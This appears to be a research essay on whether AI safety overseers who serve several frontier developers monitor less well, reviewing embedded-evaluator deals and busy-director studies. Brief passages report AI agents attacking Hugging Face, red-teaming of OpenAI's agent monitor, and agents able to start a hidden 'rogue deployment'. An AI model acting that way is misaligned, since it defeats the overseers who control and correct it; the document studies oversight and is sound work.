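# Safety overseers who serve several AI organisations: does it weaken their monitoring?

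## Who oversees AI developers, and who serves several at once

Safety overseers are people and organisations outside an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's management who check how the company handles the dangers of its systems. They include non-executive directors, trustees, independent testing organisations and government institutes. They focus mainly on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The main ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. Few people know enough about these systems to inspect them well, and some of those who do now oversee more than one developer.

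An overseer with several clients may have too little time for each, and may carry the same habits and mistakes from one company to the next. Dealings with one client may also compromise the overseer's independence from another. But an inspector who has seen the inside of two laboratories can notice what is missing in one of them. Research on company boards calls a director "busy" or "overboarded" if they hold at least a set number of board seats, three in many studies. A "board interlock" is a link between two firms created when one person sits on both boards. A director with only two seats creates an interlock but is not busy by the usual count.

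### What each overseer sees and can stop

A board committee is the overseer closest to a developer's decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its members can question executives and read internal safety assessments, and since September 2024 they have had the authority to delay a model's release until the company addresses their safety concerns. No outside tester at OpenAI has comparable power. However, members serve part-time and get much of their information through the management they oversee.

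Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is independent and separate from the company's board. Its trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of the directors. They cannot halt a release themselves, but if they conclude that the directors are neglecting safety, they can replace them. This is a considerable power, though it takes time to use.

Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their job as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. They have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that this misses a good deal, because the risks also depend on how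 a company uses and governs its models internally. It proposes embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with access to its systems, documents and employees.

An evaluator of either sort can publish findings and raise an alarm, but cannot order a company to stop. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is the most prominent evaluator in the field. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Embedded evaluators resemble bank supervisors in their access, but they lack the legal power to enforce their demands.

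Governments also test models, and their testers serve several developers by design. In August 2024 the American AI safety institute signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it early access to models but no power to veto them. That autumn, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They examined biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the effectiveness of safeguards, and each institute ran its own tests. The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

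Risk and compliance officers are a borderline case. They work for management, so they are not outsiders as trustees are, and what they can block depends on the mandate management gives them. But some work part-time for several firms at once and face the same pressures on time and loyalty.

### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

Embedding went from a proposal to a public commitment in September 2026. In a passage Gyges reproduces, Amodei called on every frontier company to grant "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Altman was also responding to alarm over an attack by OpenAI's own autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share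 AI models.

The arrangements followed within about two months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members.

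OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research specialises in detecting models that covertly work against their developers, Goodfire in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it computes), and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, in understanding model behaviour. Apollo Research describes the terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as does Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz reproduces OpenAI's description of the work with Goodfire and METR.

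| Agreement | Scope | Size and length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Six people, from October 2026 | METR publishes its risk assessments; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether monitors would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material |
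| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December 2026 | One report, on released models only |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during a major training run; a further study of monitoring under preliminary agreement | First phase limited to one run | OpenAI's protocol on publication and disclosure periods |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training through model internals | A group of interpretability researchers | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

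METR and Goodfire do different jobs at OpenAI under the same label. METR is assigned to the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It sets its own priorities within that run and looks for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire's researchers mainly help OpenAI's staff find and fix problems, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. That seems right, because a team whose findings go mainly to the company's engineers is only partly an overseer, even though its work may well make the models safer.

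Anthropic's terms on access are more generous. According to a Ukrainian account by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, METR's researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The company encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication but can still redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

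An assessment that METR published on 5 November shows how much redaction can matter. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, with wide uncertainty. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a far wider right than the categories announced in October allow. The work began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference.

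Anthropic described the cuts as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Because of the cuts, outsiders must take some of METR's reasoning on trust. By then METR was also working with OpenAI, which would like to learn some of what METR's staff know about Anthropic.

### How OpenAI's terms compare with Altman's pledge

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal company systems, but by late November OpenAI had not provided it. Transluce, one of the evaluators, states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' raw chains of thought, the working text that a model produces before it answers. They can also read selected internal tests and safety documents. They must ask OpenAI for anything more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI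 also approves each staff member beforehand, screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Apollo's assessors may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors really seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx favours interviews because employees tell outsiders things the outsiders did not think to ask about.

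The limits also cover what the evaluators can publish. Apollo cannot report something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models, which are the models outsiders are least able to study themselves. OpenAI may not demand that Apollo redact a finding merely because it is unflattering, and both evaluators can tell readers when restrictions have affected their conclusions.

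Transluce's right to report to the SSC partly makes up for this. It will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings, and can also bring it disputes over access or redaction. A finding that the public never sees can therefore still reach the body with the power to delay a release. However, Transluce's influence then depends on how much time and independence a few committee members have.

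OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak with employees beyond the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. OpenAI also presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz accepts that this is plausible but points out that the Accord asks for less than Altman did. The GovAI researchers had recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A six-week visit falls far short of that, although it is much more than testers had a year earlier.

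### One evaluator, many developers

Six organisations had announced roles as evaluators in these two programmes by the end of November, and only METR has a role in both. The overlap looks much larger when ordinary testing is included. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and SecureBio tested OpenAI's ChatGPT agent.

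METR has worked with rival companies in quick succession. According to its *Updates*, it published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and a review of part of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October. On 22 October it described a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found new weaknesses. A METR staff member had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic in the spring.

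METR's partnerships are also mostly with the same two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete directly. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on particular models or groups of models. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with developers, and all twelve concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR studied without the companies' involvement.

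AI developers sometimes share an evaluator deliberately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a single exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR asked whether AI agents inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such a deployment highly robust against attempts to shut it down. Four evaluators using different methods would have struggled to assess the industry as a whole.

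An organisation can serve several AI developers without overloading its staff. METR can send one team to Anthropic and another to OpenAI, and more donations would let it hire more people. But its teams share methods, managers and a reputation, so a flaw in METR's approach could affect its work for every developer, however well staffed each team is. METR also has ties to public bodies that might otherwise provide a separate view. It takes no money from AI companies, but it receives funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models, and it advises the European AI Office under contract.

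### Individuals with more than one role

A person who holds several roles cannot add staff in the way an organisation can. Two members of OpenAI's safety committee (the SSC) are in this position. One is Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. He announced on 9 September that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

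Few people have held positions at as many of the overseers as Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project before becoming independent in 2023. He was one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee Anthropic. He left the Trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the government's tester, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). He has also joined the committee that oversees OpenAI.

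Most of this service was sequential, which spreads knowledge and friendships but does not split anyone's time between organisations. It is unclear whether Christiano kept a post at CAISI after September, as he does not mention the agency in the statement. US conflict-of-interest law generally bars federal employees, without a waiver, from official work on matters in which an organisation they help to direct has a financial interest. A continuing post would therefore matter less for government tests of OpenAI than for his time and what he could learn about OpenAI's competitors.

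Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of the SSC the following month. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, and was its technical adviser. At the end of 2025 he still held his OpenAI and Gray Swan roles alongside his university post. Gray Swan's customers and partners include other developers. Anthropic, for instance, used a Gray Swan benchmark in November 2025 to report how well Claude Opus 4.5 resisted malicious instructions hidden in its input. Kolter is not a busy director by the textbook definition, because he held one seat at one developer, but a count of board seats would miss both the demands on his time and his connection to a rival's testing.

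### A common standards body

In autumn 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a shared safety standards body without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies had first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft White House order for one failed to win enough support within the administration.

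The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had set out what it could do to a company that broke the rules. Members of the working group had so far only considered several well-known figures for chief executive.

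If SAFA does certify auditors, it could lead every evaluator in the industry to use the same test, including those brought in to give a second opinion. METR can give two companies the same test, but it lacks this influence over other evaluators.

### Shared evaluators are common and shared directors are not

The classic interlock, in which one person sits on the boards of two companies, is the one form of shared oversight that hardly exists among AI developers. At the end of 2025, nobody sat on more than one of the boards of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, and Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board did not change that. The nearest precedent is Reid Hoffman, who was a director of both OpenAI and Microsoft until he left OpenAI's board in March 2023. One reason such links are rare is that American competition law restricts competitors from sharing directors.

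Most sharing of overseers happens below board level, among evaluators and government testers, who see more technical detail than directors do but have far less power to stop anything. A small group of individuals, including Kolter and Christiano, falls in between, combining a seat at one developer with past or present work involving another. Studies of busy directors therefore apply most directly to members of a committee like the SSC, whose other commitments may be university posts and companies rather than board seats. An organisation such as METR is more comparable to audit firms and inspectorates, which can assign more people to a job but tend to use the same methods each time.

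## What extra board seats do to a director's monitoring

Extra work elsewhere makes company directors less effective, though usually by a modest amount. Economists have studied this for more than twenty years, mostly in large listed American companies, and the most careful studies agree that the effect is negative. It is less clear how much of the harm comes from weaker monitoring, the part of the job that matters for a body like OpenAI's SSC. Directors also advise managers on strategy, and most studies use outcomes, such as a company's market value, that depend on both monitoring and advice.

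### The dispute over busy boards

The early studies compared companies whose directors held many board seats with companies whose directors held few. Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard (2003), in *Too Busy to Mind the Business?*, found no sign of harm among 3,190 American companies with assets of at least $100 million. The number of seats directors held in 1995 made no significant difference to a company's market-to-book ratio two years later. This ratio divides a company's market value by the value of its assets in the accounts, so a high figure suggests investors think well of how the company uses those assets. Fewer than 6% of the directors held three or more seats.

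The busier directors did not seem to shirk either. In a sample of 300 companies, they sat on more committees than directors with one or two seats, and at the largest companies they also chaired more of them. But Ferris and colleagues counted committee meetings and did not measure each director's effort, so their data can't distinguish a director who skimmed the meeting papers from one who studied them.

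Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They followed 508 of America's largest industrial companies from 1989 to 1995, and called a board busy if at least half of its outside directors held three or more seats. About a fifth of boards were busy. Busy boards were associated with a market-to-book ratio about 0.04 lower and a return on assets (operating profit relative to the company's assets) 0.24 percentage points lower. Fich and Shivdasani acknowledge that the difference in return on assets is not large.

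More worryingly, Fich and Shivdasani found that when a company's return on assets dropped by 50% relative to its industry, the chance that the board would force out the chief executive (CEO) rose by about 3.5 percentage points if the board was not busy, but by only 0.6 points if it was. They also found that boards with a majority of independent but busy directors were no more responsive to poor results than insider-dominated boards. Replacing a failing CEO is monitoring in a strict sense, because directors must notice bad news and act on it against management. However, the sample contained only 58 forced departures, and busy boards would account for about a dozen if their share was proportional, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

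Investors also seemed to dislike busy directors. In December 2000, news broke that Elaine Chao, an outside director of six large companies, would join the American cabinet and so leave their boards. All six share prices rose, by an average of 3.8% more than market movements would predict. Fich and Shivdasani point out that investors may have liked having a friend in government, but they also found a similar pattern in a larger sample. When a director took on a third or later seat, shares in the director's other companies fell by about 1% on average.

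Ferris and colleagues found that share prices rose by 2.1% when a company appointed its first director with three or more seats. Fich and Shivdasani reworked those numbers and inferred that shares fell by about 1.2% when the company already had such a director. Both results rest on about forty companies, but they make sense together, because one well-connected director brings experience and a reputation, while a board full of them may have nobody with time to do the work.

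The two teams disagreed partly because they measured busyness differently. Ferris and colleagues mostly used the average number of seats per director, which one very busy person can distort. In 1993 the three outside directors of the casino company MGM Grand averaged 3.7 seats, but only because one held eight. Clorox's six outside directors averaged 2.7, yet half were busy. When Fich and Shivdasani used the average on their own data, they found no significant link to company value either.

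The two sides had also studied different kinds of companies, and each side's result held for the kind it had studied. *Going Overboard?* (Cashman, Gillan and Jun, 2012) repeated both analyses on more recent data, covering about 2,000 companies between 1999 and 2008. Having more busy directors went with a lower market value relative to assets among the very large companies in the S&P 500 index, but with a higher one among smaller companies.

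Most of the disagreement disappeared when Cashman and colleagues compared each company with itself over time instead of with other companies. This method, called firm fixed effects, removes the influence of a company's permanent traits, such as its history or line of business. Busy directors were then associated with lower company values in both groups. When one independent director became busy, market value relative to assets fell by about 2%. Simply classifying directors with three or more seats as busy worked about as well as more elaborate measures that accounted for their committee work, executive jobs and the complexity of the companies they served.

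### Why a count of seats misleads

Even the improved comparison has a basic weakness, because the number of seats a director holds reflects talent as well as workload. Ferris and colleagues found that directors of more profitable companies tended to hold more seats and to gain new ones. A talented director with five seats may do better on each board than an ordinary director with one, but worse than they would with only two. A study comparing these two directors would find no harm from extra seats, even though they had weakened the talented director's work.

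How directors are chosen can also make busy ones look worse than they are. A CEO who wants little scrutiny may prefer directors with no time to ask questions. Ferris and colleagues cite work by Anil Shivdasani and David Yermack (1999), who found that new directors were more likely to hold several other seats when the CEO took part in choosing them. If such a company performs badly, the CEO's dominance may explain both the poor performance and the presence of busy directors.

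Directors also choose their companies. Fich and Shivdasani found that busy outside directors were more likely to leave after poor results. That leaves fewer of them on the boards of failing companies, which makes the busy directors who remain on other boards look better than they are. Comparing the same company over time does not remove this bias, because its results and its board change together.

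A study of AI developers would face the same difficulty and would have far fewer companies to compare. Comparing Paul Christiano with a less experienced committee member who has no other role would not isolate the effect of his other commitments on his monitoring. A developer that recruits a prominent critic to its board probably also differs from its rivals in other ways that affect safety.

### What happens when a director's workload suddenly changes

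Several researchers have avoided this problem by studying events that change a director's workload but not the director. The events must also be unrelated to the company whose performance the researchers measure.

Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014), in *Distracted Directors*, used the deaths of board members to study the effect of extra work on the directors who remained. Suppose a director sits on the boards of companies A and B, and another member of A's board dies. If the two shared a committee at A, the survivor has to take on some of the dead colleague's work and has less time for B. If they served on different committees, the survivor has also lost a colleague but gained little extra work. Comparing what happens to B in the two cases therefore isolates the effect of the extra work.

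The researchers found 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007, which gave them 2,551 cases of a linked company like B. When the death was sudden, share prices fell by 1.55% at the companies whose director had gained committee work and barely moved at the others, a difference of 1.74 percentage points. An outside event like this, which takes an overseer's time away from one organisation, is called an attention shock.

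A fall in share prices shows only what investors expected. But Falato and colleagues also found that the affected companies' reported earnings became less reliable and their CEOs' pay rose, as one would expect if the board were monitoring less well. Share prices fell more when the directors were already busy, and when the extra work came from an audit committee, whose duties are probably the most time-consuming. A smaller analysis of 189 CEO deaths gave similar results.

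Hauser (2018), in *Busy Directors and Firm Performance*, studied the opposite case, directors who gained time. When one company buys another, the acquired company's board usually disappears and its members lose a seat. Hauser followed companies that had no part in the merger but had those directors on their boards. Among S&P 1500 companies, losing one outside seat was associated with an increase of about 0.3% in return on assets, or nearly $6 million in operating income at the median company.

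These directors seem to have spent some of the time they gained on their remaining boards. They were about 4% more likely to join a committee on each of those boards, and about 3% more likely to become chair of one. Performance improved most when the lost board had been far away, which suggests that the saved time and travel were the reason. If directors had instead improved by going through a merger, distance should not have mattered. Hauser also checked companies whose directors faced takeover bids that later collapsed, and found no evidence that a bid alone improved performance.

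Daniliuc, Li and Wee (2021), in *Busy directors and firm performance*, extended Hauser's sample and again found that companies did better after their directors lost a seat on another board. The gains were larger when the lost seat was in a different industry. If that is because knowledge carries over between similar companies, an AI safety expert may lose less by serving two developers than a director does by serving a bank and an airline.

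Masulis and Zhang (2018), in *How Valuable are Independent Directors?*, used a much wider range of events. They studied S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2013 and generally classed a director as distracted if outside events took up at least half of the company's financial year. Some events were personal, such as a serious illness or a major award. Others happened at another company where the director sat on the board, such as a merger, a change of CEO, falling profits or an investigation into financial misconduct. By this definition, about 22% of independent directors were distracted in a typical year.

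Distraction made directors 1.2 percentage points more likely to miss at least a quarter of board meetings. This is a large relative increase, since only 2.4% of directors in the whole sample missed that many, but most distracted directors still attended. On a typical board of nine, having one distracted director was associated with a return on assets about half a percentage point lower, or roughly 3% of the median, and a ratio of market value to assets about 2% lower.

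The most common distraction in these data was a falling share price at another of the director's companies. A poor director might harm both companies without being distracted, so Masulis and Zhang repeated the analysis without events that reflect badly on the director, and separately with only illnesses and awards. The results for illnesses and awards were generally of similar size, though less certain because there were fewer cases. This is fairly convincing evidence that distraction has a real effect.

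A director's main job can also distract them from board work. The W. P. Carey School of Business' *When asking a busy person can backfire* describes a study of executives who serve as independent directors at other companies. When their employers' shares were among the worst-performing fifth, these executives missed more of the other company's board meetings. That company's return on assets fell by 2.7% and its market value by about 6%, compared with similar companies. This is closer to the situation of Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC and holds a university post.

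Studies disagree on whether an attention shock does more harm when the director is already overloaded. Falato and colleagues found that it does, but Masulis and Zhang found that distractions mattered more among directors with fewer than three seats. Masulis and Zhang also tested a shock similar to the one Falato and colleagues used, the illness or departure of a fellow committee member at another company, and found only weak effects. One possible explanation is that a director with five boards already contributes little to each, so a crisis elsewhere reduces that contribution less. In that case, a small effect of distraction would not mean that the director was monitoring well.

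### Directors favour their more prestigious boards

*Independent Director Incentives* (Masulis and Mobbs, 2014) found that directors who serve several companies put more effort into their more prestigious boards. When outside events raised a company's rank among a director's seats, the director attended more of its meetings and the company's performance improved. Directors were also less willing to leave their more prestigious boards, even when those companies did badly. Companies with more directors who ranked them highly were more likely to force out a CEO after poor results.

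Masulis and Mobbs also found, in their earlier paper *Independent Director Reputation Incentives* (2013), that companies took fewer actions that hurt shareholders when more of their independent directors ranked the seat highly. In both papers, they explain the results by reputation, arguing that directors work hardest where success or failure will be most visible.

Sharing a director with a famous AI developer could weaken monitoring at a small one. Suppose a safety specialist joined the boards of both OpenAI and a start-up with forty employees. The start-up would gain a respected name, but the specialist would have a strong reason to give OpenAI priority. The start-up would suffer most during an emergency at OpenAI, when the specialist would be least likely to read the start-up's test results carefully. OpenAI might notice no difference, so a study of the larger company alone would miss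 the harm to the start-up.

But safety specialists may not behave like ordinary directors. An ordinary director's reputation depends largely on the success of large, well-known companies. Someone who joined a board because they fear an AI catastrophe might give more time to whichever developer seemed more dangerous, and a disaster at an obscure start-up would damage their reputation too. Nobody has tested this, and the industry has hardly any shared directors to study.

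The studies may also understate the problem for overseers of AI organisations. Masulis and Zhang excluded cases in which the two companies had a significant business connection, and directors in their sample almost never held two seats in the same industry. A crisis at one company therefore usually didn't coincide with a crisis at the other. AI developers use similar methods and face similar attacks, so a newly discovered danger could require an overseer to do urgent work at two of them at once.

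### Connections help with advice more than with oversight

The main evidence in favour of busy directors comes from young companies. In *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?*, Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013) found that busy directors were good for companies that had recently listed on the stock market. Unlike most researchers in the field, they counted seats at private companies as well as listed ones. According to Masulis and Zhang, Field et al. attributed the benefit to the directors' advice, since busy directors are not expected to monitor closely.

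Frontier AI developers are also young and fast-growing, so they too may benefit from busy directors who help them raise money or find customers. But a director's contacts can help a new company even if the director barely looks at its internal controls, whereas a safety overseer has to examine those controls.

The merger method can also be used to examine monitoring and advice separately. Like Hauser, Anna Bergman Brown, Jing Dai and Emanuel Zur studied directors who lost a board seat when the company was acquired, but they also recorded how well connected the lost board had been (*Are Directors Holding Multiple Board Seats Too Busy or Well-Connected?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). On average, both monitoring and advice improved at the directors' remaining companies. When the lost board had been very well connected, though, the quality of advice stayed the same or got worse, because the directors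 had lost useful contacts as well as work.

Monitoring of financial reports, however, depended on how busy the directors were, and their connections made no significant difference. This is probably the most important result here for safety oversight, because it suggests that a director's contacts do not make up for lost time when the task is to check what management reports. But the connections in the study were between ordinary boards, and these may help less with monitoring than inside knowledge of a second AI laboratory would.

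Executives who served as outside directors improved less after losing a seat than other directors did. Brown and colleagues think these executives may have spent the extra time on their main jobs. A committee member with a demanding post elsewhere might do the same, so fewer board seats would not necessarily mean more oversight.

Work within a single company can also crowd out other work. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, examined boards on which most independent directors served on at least two of the three main committees (audit, pay and nominations). Across 10,636 company-years from 1998 to 2006, these boards were better monitors, in that they were more likely to replace a CEO after poor results, paid less excess compensation and allowed less manipulation of earnings.

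Yet the same companies were worth less, and investors' response to their acquisitions was 1.5 percentage points less favourable. The loss of value was greatest at complex companies, where directors' advice matters most. The researchers concluded that directors had spent time on oversight at the expense of strategy. Judged only by market value, these boards would look like failures, even though they did more of the oversight that a safety committee exists to provide.

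### The mix of roles matters as well as the number

In a more recent piece, *Are Corporate Board Members Too Busy to Do Their Jobs Well?* (Journal of Management Studies), Shelby Gai and J. Yo-Jud Cheng argue that counting board seats treats very different jobs as the same. A chair or lead independent director has far more to do than a member who attends a few meetings a year. They found weaker governance where directors held more leadership positions or sat on the same type of committee at several companies, and stronger governance where directors served on a broader mix of committees.

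The finding about repeated committee work is surprising, since one might expect someone who sits on three audit committees to be especially good at auditing. Gai and Cheng think that varied roles help directors divide and prioritise their attention, while repeating the same demanding job on several boards overloads them. If the same holds for AI, it would be a reason not to appoint one expert to the safety committees of several developers, although that is where the expert's knowledge is most useful.

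It is too early to put much weight on that comparison. Trained accountants are plentiful, so a company that loses a specialist from its audit committee can find another. In AI safety, the alternative to an expert who sits on three safety committees may be someone who cannot follow the technical discussion. Gai and Cheng's result is also in some tension with that of Cashman and colleagues, who found that taking account of committee work added little to the simple count in explaining company value. Gai and Cheng, however, were looking at the quality of governance.

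### Which results apply to safety oversight

Market value and profit are poor measures of how well a safety overseer does the job. Delaying a dangerous model may cost the company a lot of money, and approving it may raise profits for years before anything goes wrong. The more useful studies measure whether directors check information from management, catch misconduct or act against executives.

| Outcome | Effect of busy or distracted directors | Nearest equivalent at an AI developer |
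|---|---|---|
| Attendance | More missed meetings (Masulis and Zhang) | Missing a safety briefing |
| Reliability of accounts | Less reliable when workload rises (Falato and colleagues) | Failing to question management's safety assessments |
| Fraud lawsuits | No significant link (Ferris and colleagues) | Missing concealed misconduct |
| Dismissal of a failing CEO | Weaker response to poor results (Fich and Shivdasani) | Failing to act on a serious warning |
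| Results of acquisitions | Worse (Masulis and Zhang) | Approving a release without proper scrutiny |
| Profit and market value | Usually lower | None that is close |

The main evidence that busy directors monitor as well as others comes from fraud lawsuits. Ferris and colleagues compared 133 companies that faced such lawsuits between 1996 and 1998 with similar companies that did not. Outside directors of the sued companies held an average of 1.98 board seats, compared with 1.86 for those of the other companies, a difference too small to rule out chance. However, the sample was small, and some of the sued companies may not have committed fraud. The same paper mentions an earlier study by Mark Beasley (1996) of cases that led to action by the American securities regulator. Beasley found that fraud was more common where outside directors held more seats.

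Accounting quality is the closest parallel to the SSC's work, because both require outsiders to decide whether to trust management's account of the company. Masulis and Zhang measured it by the audit fees a company paid beyond what its size, complexity and risks would explain. Unusually high fees tend to indicate problems with the accounts. Companies with more distracted independent directors had higher unexplained fees, mainly when those directors sat on the audit committee.

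The effect on actual misconduct was small. Masulis and Zhang estimated that increasing the share of distracted independent directors from zero to a third would raise the probability of fraud from 41.99% to 42.29%, and the probability that the company would have to correct its accounts from 63.34% to 63.52%. The starting figures are high because they come from a special sample with many problem companies. External auditors and regulators also check company accounts, which may limit the damage when a director pays less attention, but AI developers have fewer such checks.

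Acquisitions may be a better comparison for the decision to release a model. In both cases management brings a proposal, the board receives a lot of technical material, and approval is hard to undo. Masulis and Zhang studied 2,659 completed acquisitions and found that when the proportion of distracted independent directors was about 13 percentage points higher, the buyer's share price did about half a percentage point worse around the announcement. That difference is substantial because the median gain was only 0.6%.

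Distraction did the most harm here among directors with experience of acquisitions, and had no significant effect among those without it. By analogy, the SSC would lose more if Christiano or Kolter had no time for it for a month than if a member with no technical background were absent. Technical experts are also the people other organisations most want to recruit.

Distraction also did more damage to market value and accounting quality at companies that outsiders find hard to understand. Masulis and Zhang identified these companies by combining several signs, such as complex operations and disagreement among financial analysts. Outsiders know little about what frontier developers do with unreleased models, so the average effect in these studies may be lower than the effect on a safety committee.

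Boivie, Bednar, Aguilera and Andrus (2016), in *Are Boards Designed to Fail?*, reviewed research on what stops directors from obtaining, processing and sharing the information they need to monitor a company. Other jobs and board seats are among the obstacles, but so are infrequent meetings, reluctance to challenge colleagues, and the size and complexity of large companies. Boivie and colleagues concluded that boards of such companies are unlikely to monitor managers effectively all the time, but can do more at particular events that call for a decision.

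By that reasoning, the SSC is better placed to judge whether OpenAI should release a particular model than to follow how the company uses its models internally from day to day.

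## How stretched time changes what inspectors and evaluators find

An overseer with several clients can have time to spare in a normal year and too little in a bad one. In an illustrative example with invented numbers, an overseer works 1,800 hours a year and has four AI developers as clients. Each needs 300 hours of routine work, or 1,200 in total, which leaves 600 spare. A crisis at one developer, such as a serious security breach, takes another 400 hours. The overseer can fit in one crisis, but a second brings the total to 2,000 hours, so some of the work won't get done.

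Suppose each of the four developers has a 10% chance of a crisis in any year. If the crises are independent, there is a 65.6% chance of none, a 29.2% chance of exactly one, and a 5.2% chance of two or more, which would overload the overseer. If a shared cause always strikes all four at once, the chance of overload is 10%, and the work then comes to 2,800 hours. The overseer falls short by an average of about 12 hours per year if the crises are independent and 100 hours per year if they share a cause.

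The result also depends heavily on the number of clients.

| Clients | Routine hours | Chance of overload if crises are independent | Chance of overload if all crises come together | Hours needed if every client has a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 0% | 0% | 1,400 |
| 3 | 900 | 0.1% | 10% | 2,100 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 5.2% | 10% | 2,800 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 41% | 10% | 3,500 |

With five clients, routine work leaves too little time for even one crisis, so independent crises would overload the overseer in about two years out of five. In most of those years the overseer would be only 100 hours short. With two clients, the overseer could cope with a crisis at both.

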